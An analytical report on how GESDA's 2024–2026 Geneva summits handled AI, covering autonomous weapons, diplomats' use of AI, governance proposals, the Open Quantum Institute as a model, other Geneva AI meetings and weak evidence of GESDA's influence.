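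Mehran Gul, a technology strategist who wrote *The New Geography of Innovation*, said in his 2025 keynote, "Beyond the Duopoly", that the United States and China still dominate technology but that innovation is spreading. He said countries in Europe and Asia could change that balance as they position themselves for AI and other coming technologies. He argued that the internet and the mobile phone had given the United States a "staggering" amount of soft power, and sometimes hard power, and that people now recognise AI as a shift of the same scale.

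The history Gul cited supports the opposite conclusion, because if the last two shifts concentrated power in one country, the next may too. His argument depends on other governments having learned from that experience and acting sooner, but even governments that recognise the opportunity need chips, money and researchers to take it.

A smaller state can instead seek influence over one part of the technology. Chris Leck, a chief technology officer in the Singapore prime minister's office, told the 2025 summit how his country uses its strength in semiconductors to shape global technical standards, as Heilprin reports. Hilal Lashuel of the Qatar Foundation wanted small nations to act as a "bridging power" in equal partnerships. Many of the poorest countries can do neither. Participants that year noted that one person in three has never used the internet.

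### Autonomous weapons

Valovaya told the 2024 plenary that she had grown up on Isaac Asimov's novels, whose first law of robotics forbids robots from injuring humans. As an adult she was disappointed to learn that no international treaty prohibits AI or autonomous systems from killing a person. She concluded that the world should have at least some basic principles for research and development. Adriana Mira, El Salvador's vice foreign minister, wanted to ask the biggest countries not to use science and technology as weapons at all.

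The subject came up again in 2025, when, Heilprin writes, the discussions treated lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making each decision, as an urgent opportunity for anticipatory governance. By Valovaya's reasoning about cloud seeding, it was already late for anticipatory governance. Ignazio Cassis had said in 2024 that nobody anticipated the consequences when drones emerged. Armed forces that already have drones in service have much more to give up than those still planning to buy them.

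Beatrice Fihn, a disarmament campaigner who directs the Lex International Fund, argued that diplomats should stop avoiding conflict. She called for "friction as a catalyst for meaningful compromise", and asked politicians to be more honest with the public about how complex global problems are and how long they take to solve. Both points are sensible, because a text that every state accepts without dispute probably requires little of any of them, and voters who expect a quick result may give up on a negotiation that needs ten years.

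But friction helps only when the parties have a reason to keep negotiating. A state that expects to lead in autonomous weapons can leave the talks, or prolong them while it builds the weapons. Fihn also doesn't specify what the compromise should contain. A ban on weapons that target people, a requirement for human approval of each attack and a limit on where such systems may operate would each divide states differently. Heilprin's account records no proposal of that kind from Fihn or anyone else.

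### AI as a tool for diplomats

The 2024 programme used "augmenting" diplomacy to mean giving officials better knowledge, partly with the help of AI. Rebeca Grynspan, secretary-general of the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, said she had just hired the first person in her organisation who knew something about AI. She did not see how officials could think about global rules for things they do not understand, and wanted her whole management team, herself included, to take GESDA's planned leadership course.

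Fernando Espinosa Olivera, Mexico's deputy permanent representative in Geneva, came closest to describing AI in a negotiation, though in his account it helps the negotiator prepare and takes no part in the bargaining. He was on a panel about the Anticipation Observatory, an app in which AI searches the Radar along with laws, market data, news and public debate. He said he needed such precise, curated information in the World Health Organization talks on a pandemic treaty. He also valued AI for making material in other languages accessible, which he thought would give a more democratic view.

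Matthias Troyer, who leads quantum computing at Microsoft, was more guarded. He told the same panel that AI is useful as an interface because people can question data in ordinary language and get a summary with its sources. But he warned against adding to the hype, and said a way to connect AI with trusted scientific fact is missing. This concern applies directly to the Observatory's Radar, which is already a summary. If AI summarized it again, any doubts its writers had kept could be lost.

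Sarah Kenderdine, who heads a museum laboratory at EPFL, presented an installation called the Geneva Public Portal to Anticipation. Visitors pick one of 116 fields from the Radar and answer five questions, and ChatGPT and an image generator turn their choices into a story and a picture of the future. In early tests the system produced many dystopian scenarios. GESDA attributes this to existing visions of the future being gloomy. Kenderdine's team rewrote the system's instructions to make the results "more creative" and to keep out offensive biases and shocking images.

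Steering visitors away from dystopias may well make for a better exhibit, but it involves a judgement about what is desirable. Hengartner had told the summit two days earlier that the Radar avoids considering what is desirable as far as possible. The choice matters because GESDA intends to use visitors' feedback in its other initiatives, and people who have seen brighter futures may worry less about AI.

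The 2024 summit also included a briefing on "The Future of International Relations" by Thomas Biersteker of the Geneva Graduate Institute. He expected informal groups of states, and bodies that bring governments together with companies and charities, to keep displacing formal organisations over the next five years. GESDA's summary of his forecasts, which run to 25 years, does not mention AI.

### Safety and the conduct of AI companies

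The 2024 and 2025 summits gave little attention to how to align advanced AI with human intentions or how the companies building it should behave. No session title in 2024 refers to either subject. GESDA's account of the 2025 themes describes sessions on AI in science, technological rivalry and quantum computing, but none on either subject. Both may have come up in the closed workshops. GESDA announced a session on trust and transparency for 2023, which suggests that it had once planned to give the reliability of AI more attention.

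Among the speakers from industry, OpenAI's Donovan discussed intellectual property and DeepMind's Koivuniemi discussed scientific discovery. These subjects are reasonable for a science summit and comfortable for the companies. An audience of diplomats might have learned more by asking the two companies what tests a model must pass before release and who outside the company can check the results.

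### The 2026 agenda

GESDA gave AI more prominence in 2026. On the opening morning Marilyne Andersen said that AI "will be everywhere on the agenda", according to the French agency report in La Télé. She linked this to the world AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The German version of the same report, Südostschweiz's *KI und Geschwindigkeitsrekorde der Wissenschaft auf dem Prüfstand* (2026), reports her saying only that AI was on the agenda, as it is everywhere. The French version is safer to rely on because it quotes her directly. Even so, GESDA's pre-event description names AI under only two of its five themes, "Machines" and "Society".

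"Society" grouped AI in education with disinformation and digital warfare. For "Machines", GESDA described AI, quantum technology and robotics as partners in solving hard problems and as "agents with real power over our lives", and asked "what rules can the world still agree on?" The word "still" implies that agreement has become harder, a more sober starting point than Valovaya's praise for a universal compact two years before. The question is broad enough to cover the safety of AI and the conduct of its makers, but it does not specify whether the rules should bind governments, companies or the design of the machines. Those would need different negotiators, because states can promise one another not to deploy a weapon, but only a developer can change how it trains a model.

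Peter Brabeck-Letmathe opened the meeting by saying that research that once took years now takes months, weeks or even days, and that people must take time to anticipate what comes next. Suresh had warned in 2024 that the period in which anyone can foresee a technology's uses was shrinking. If both are right, the summit's fixed horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years suit AI less well than they suit slower fields, and some of the dates will be outdated when diplomats return a year later.

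## From discussion to governance: proposals, initiatives and results

AI forecasts that go out of date within a year are a poor basis for fixed rules. At the 2025 summit, one speaker wanted governments to start preparing laws much earlier, another wanted regulators to learn by experiment, and a third wanted companies to help pay for basic research. GESDA's accounts of the summit mention no draft text, budget or responsible body for any of these ideas.

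### Who would have to act

According to GESDA, Tatiana Valovaya of the UN Office at Geneva wanted the world to anticipate the problems of the next 5, 10 and 15 years and "what kind of legal instruments we need" for them. Only states can adopt such instruments, probably through the UN General Assembly or a treaty conference. The most important states are moving apart on AI. Wyckoff (2026) reports in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the UN's forum on AI is advancing, but China aims to build an alternative set of institutions.

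Even willing states would struggle to decide the terms of an agreement. Simon Cleobury, who heads arms control at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), asked whether an agreement on autonomous weapons made now would be "out of date tomorrow", according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 3* (2026). An agreement meant for the AI of 2041 could still set procedures, such as which systems developers must report, who may inspect them and how the parties amend the list. It could hardly set technical limits, and the Radar's AI brief would be little help in drafting them because it contains no measurable thresholds.

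Matt James, executive director of the Colossal Foundation, called for international "sandboxes" while speaking about synthetic biology. A regulatory sandbox lets a developer test a product under the authorities' supervision, usually with some of the normal rules relaxed. Heilprin reports that James complained that regulators fall further behind every day they talk without acting. James has an interest in faster approval, since he is also chief animal officer of Colossal Biosciences and his foundation promotes the genetic restoration of species.

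An international sandbox would need regulators from several countries to agree on which rules to relax, who pays if a test causes harm, and whether to accept each other's test results. A laboratory can keep an engineered animal behind a fence, but testers learn little about an AI agent unless it interacts with real people and software, which it could also harm. A company already allowed to sell its model also has little reason to enter a sandbox.

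In *GESDA Summit Draws to Close With Commitment to BCI Governance*, Heilprin (2025) reports that Sabine Monauni, Liechtenstein's deputy prime minister, described her country as a "first mover" in regulating blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. Monauni argued that small countries can be laboratories for others. A small country can act without waiting for other countries to consent, though they don't have to accept what it finds.

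Karthik Ramani, a professor of mechanical engineering at Purdue University, proposed a tax to fund the basic academic research that companies rely on for talent and ideas. The argument fits AI well, because AI developers recruit from universities and build on published work. National parliaments would have to pass the tax, and Heilprin gives no rate, tax base or rule for distributing the money. A country that acted alone would pay the whole cost of research that everyone can read, and its companies could threaten to move. Other participants praised the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a voluntary European partnership between public bodies and drug companies. Companies may accept such a partnership more readily than a tax, but they can refuse to join.

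The AI measure with the clearest budget came from a single country, Poland. Andrzej Szeptycki of the Polish science ministry said his government had decided to spend €1 billion on AI by 2030. He wanted language models trained in Polish, partly for quality and partly because foreign models can promote biased narratives, and he said that local standards must protect the investment. Poland can do this without another country's agreement. It had made the decision before Szeptycki spoke, so the spending did not result from the summit.

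### The Open Quantum Institute as the model

GESDA has got furthest in quantum technology. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers can't solve. They are scarce and expensive, so most countries could be left without access. GESDA's response was the Open Quantum Institute, which it presented at the 2022 summit and launched at the next one. CERN began hosting the institute in March 2024, with support from UBS.

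CERN brought the partnership technical staff, the trust of its member governments and a tradition of sharing results, and UBS brought money, all of which GESDA lacked. The institute looks for uses of quantum computing that serve the UN's development goals and tries to widen access to quantum computers. In 2025 it published a report, co-signed by intergovernmental organisations, on the divide between countries and the security threats that quantum computing may bring. GESDA also co-funds a three-year competition with Google Quantum AI for useful quantum algorithms, and 20 teams had reached the semi-finals by the 2025 summit.

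At the same summit, UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, announced a three-year consultation on quantum technology, with GESDA as a founding partner. Amal Kasry, who runs basic sciences at UNESCO, cited a survey in which 70% of respondents came from the Global South and a third of those countries had no access to the technology. The figure supports the institute's diagnosis, but showing that the institute has improved access would require a count of the teams that obtained computing time and a record of what they did with it.

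Heilprin reports that Fabiola Gianotti, then head of CERN, called the institute a "quantum diplomacy tool". The description is fair if diplomacy means getting countries to work together, but the institute does not make rules and can't require a company to share a machine or a government to limit a weapon. It is still the best evidence that a discussion at GESDA can lead to an organisation with a home and a budget.

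GESDA is now trying to repeat the process with brain-computer interfaces, devices that read or stimulate brain activity. Patrick Aebischer said in 2025 that the subject was "mature enough" for GESDA to act and proposed "a coalition of the willing". Heilprin lists seven organisations in talks: the Defitech foundation, the WHO Foundation, the Wyss Center, the Qatar Foundation, the OECD, EPFL and Geneva's university hospitals. None had yet become the initiative's host or main funder. AI helps interpret brain signals, so rules for these devices would also govern one narrow use of AI.

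GESDA also trains diplomats and scientists, which doesn't require a new institution. At its Science Diplomacy Week in 2026, participants had to decide whether to act on early signs that a technology was risky or wait for better data. Policymakers and scientists then swapped roles to simulate the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons, choosing between a ban, a moratorium and regulation. The course covered risks that the Radar's AI brief leaves out. For instance, Jean-Marc Rickli of the GCSP discussed how combining AI with synthetic biology could make biological weapons easier to design.

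The exercise also exposed a limit of training, which can help diplomats argue more effectively but cannot prevent one state from blocking an agreement. By GESDA's account, the scientist Noel Sharkey warned about "killer robots" in 2007 and talks in Geneva began eleven years ago, yet governments are still stuck on basic definitions while armies use such systems. GESDA concedes that "the action part is where we keep getting stuck". It says this is because states decide by consensus and the convention under which they are negotiating has no scientific advisory board.

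### What exists for AI

GESDA has no AI body comparable to the Open Quantum Institute. *New Initiatives* lists three fields in which GESDA is considering action: neurotechnology, the engineering of ecosystems, and peace and war. It includes AI as one of the tools for altering ecosystems. A Digital Watch profile describes plans to launch initiatives similar to the quantum institute from July 2026. Its five examples are the same three fields plus space and synthetic biology, and do not include AI.

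The closest precedent, the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative (I-DAIR), is older and began outside GESDA. It aimed to carry out the recommendations of a UN panel on digital cooperation by organising research on AI for health. Amandeep Gill, who had helped lead the panel's work and later became the UN's technology envoy, ran its start-up phase from the Geneva Graduate Institute. GESDA tested and improved the idea. According to its article *I-DAIR launches its incubation phase*, the foundation organised scientific consultations and a review by 15 experts under one of its board members, Matthias Egger. I-DAIR has since become HealthAI, which helps countries regulate AI in medicine.

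In October 2026 a new network on AI held its first meeting at the summit. The Swiss news agency, in a single sentence carried by La Télé, describes it as a collaboration network on innovation linked to the dual uses of AI, meaning civilian and military ones. The report doesn't name the network, its members or its funder. Its purpose is also unclear, because "innovation" could mean helping companies sell civilian AI to armed forces, keeping civilian AI out of weapons, or finding peaceful uses for military research. The first two aims conflict over whether to lower or raise barriers between the civilian and military markets.

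GESDA's network may also duplicate the work of a larger institution in Geneva unless it has different members or a narrower task. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, launched a permanent centre on AI, peace and security there in 2026. The centre combines research, dialogue and training, and already connects interested parties from around the world.

GESDA does not explain why quantum computing got an institute and AI did not, so any explanation is inference. The most likely explanation is that nobody was filling this role for quantum computing, whereas several international organisations were already working on AI when GESDA held its first summit. It is also harder to find a host for an AI institute. CERN could offer researchers access to quantum machines, but the most capable AI models belong to companies that decide who may examine them. Funding may be another obstacle, since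 GESDA received none for "new solutions" in 2024.

AI governance may still have a gap that an institute like the quantum institute could fill. Wyckoff reports that experts discussing the 2026 summits broadly agreed that the world needs independent evaluation of AI beyond the government-backed safety institutes, and more data on how people use deployed systems. An institute that gave researchers in poorer countries supervised access to leading models would resemble the quantum institute quite closely. Companies would have to open those models to outsiders, and no speaker at a GESDA summit appears to have proposed such an institute.

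### GESDA among Geneva's AI meetings

Meanwhile, UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a 40-member scientific panel that assesses the evidence on AI, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The panel advises but cannot set rules. The Dialogue is a forum for comparing policies and discussing cooperation, and development and the digital divide are prominent in its mandate, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*.

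The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 4,200 participants. According to the research institute IISD, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave them four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Of these, GESDA's public programmes have mostly neglected safety and red lines. The Dialogue will reconvene in New York in May 2027, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity*.

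AI for Good, held the same week, is an annual summit on practical uses of AI. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital agency, organises it. ITU's members are 194 states and more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies. The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) puts attendance at the summit at over 12,000.

| Meeting | Organiser | Dates | Attendance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
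| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | United Nations | 6–7 July 2026 | More than 4,200, from over 170 countries | EEAS |
| AI for Good | ITU, with the Swiss government as co-convenor | 7–9 July 2026 | More than 12,000, from 177 countries | Geneva Graduate Institute |
| GESDA Summit | GESDA | 14–15 October 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | La Télé |

GESDA cannot match these meetings in size or mandate, but it can take a longer view than a negotiation usually allows and discuss AI alongside neurotechnology and synthetic biology. It has also taken part in discussions of more serious risks outside its own summit. GCSP's *The Essential Convergence* lists Martin Müller of GESDA as a speaker for an event on a global compact on extreme AI risks, held the day the Dialogue opened.

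The next large meeting is the Geneva AI Summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the dates at the Dialogue. He said Switzerland wanted to involve developing countries and to connect rule-making with science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The second aim is close to GESDA's own. The government plans to spend nearly CHF 6 million to organise the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). GESDA's 2024 summit cost less than a quarter of that, excluding staff.

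GESDA does not appear to have a formal role in the 2027 summit. Its clearest link to the summit is the government's delegate, Gianotti, who ran CERN when it took in the quantum institute and spoke at GESDA's 2025 summit. Her task includes encouraging possible initiatives and outcomes, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a page by the Swiss communications office (OFCOM), so she could draw on her experience with the quantum institute if she wanted an AI counterpart to it. The government also gives a "Road to Geneva" label to preparatory events, including the Trust Valley Days, a meeting on digital trust in Lausanne (ICTjournal, *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026).

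### Evidence of influence

GESDA's strongest claim to have influenced international rules concerns neurotechnology. It states on its summit web page that the Radar "supported" a resolution on the subject at the UN Human Rights Council, but does not identify the resolution or explain how the Radar supported it. In October 2022, the Council adopted resolution 51/3, which asked its advisory committee to study neurotechnology and human rights. It adopted another resolution on the subject in 2025. The first Radar came out a year before resolution 51/3, so the timing is consistent with GESDA's claim.

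The timing alone is weak evidence, because others had raised the issue earlier. The OECD published a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019, and Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity in 2021. A reference to the Radar in the Council's documents, or a statement from a sponsoring government that it had used the Radar, would make the claim credible. GESDA offers neither, and "supported" could mean anything from GESDA giving drafting advice to one diplomat reading the brief. The claim is unproven, and it concerns neurotechnology rather than AI.

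GESDA's descriptions of the wider effect of its work are inconsistent. Heilprin, writing for the foundation, wrote that leaders at the 2025 summit saw a new consensus on anticipatory governance "stabilizing international scientific cooperation". The foundation's impact report on the same summit describes science as "under attack", with collaborations ended, funding withdrawn and researchers refused visas. The impact report is more believable, since Heilprin names no collaboration that the new consensus has saved.

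The reach figures are weak as well. Few people watched the 2025 sessions on YouTube, though a talk on AI and scientific discovery was among the three most popular videos. GESDA counted 238 press articles, twice as many as in 2024, but 66% of them (about 157) concerned the appearance of one philanthropist, Güler Sabancı, whom the Turkish media covered widely. Without those articles, coverage would have fallen by about a third, from roughly 119 articles to about 81.

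A defender of GESDA could argue that diplomatic meetings work through the people who attend. The 2025 speakers included the heads of CERN and the ITU, the chief scientist of the World Health Organization and Jürg Lauber, the Swiss ambassador who was presiding over the Human Rights Council. If one of them changed a programme because of a conversation at the summit, that could matter more than a million views. This is a good argument, and it means that a small YouTube audience does not settle whether the summit succeeds. But it also makes a successful summit very hard to distinguish from one that had no effect.

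Some kinds of evidence could distinguish between them, such as a government citing the Radar in a negotiating paper or a delegate tracing a clause in an agreed text to a particular workshop. Fernando Espinosa Olivera, the Mexican diplomat on the 2024 panel, came closest to providing such evidence. He said he needed curated information of this kind for the pandemic talks, but did not say it had changed Mexico's position. GESDA could also ask participants a year later what they had done differently, and put the same question to similar diplomats who had not attended.

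The simplest step would be to publish the recommendations from the summit's closed workshops. If GESDA also named the body meant to act on each one, outsiders could check a year later whether that body had done so.
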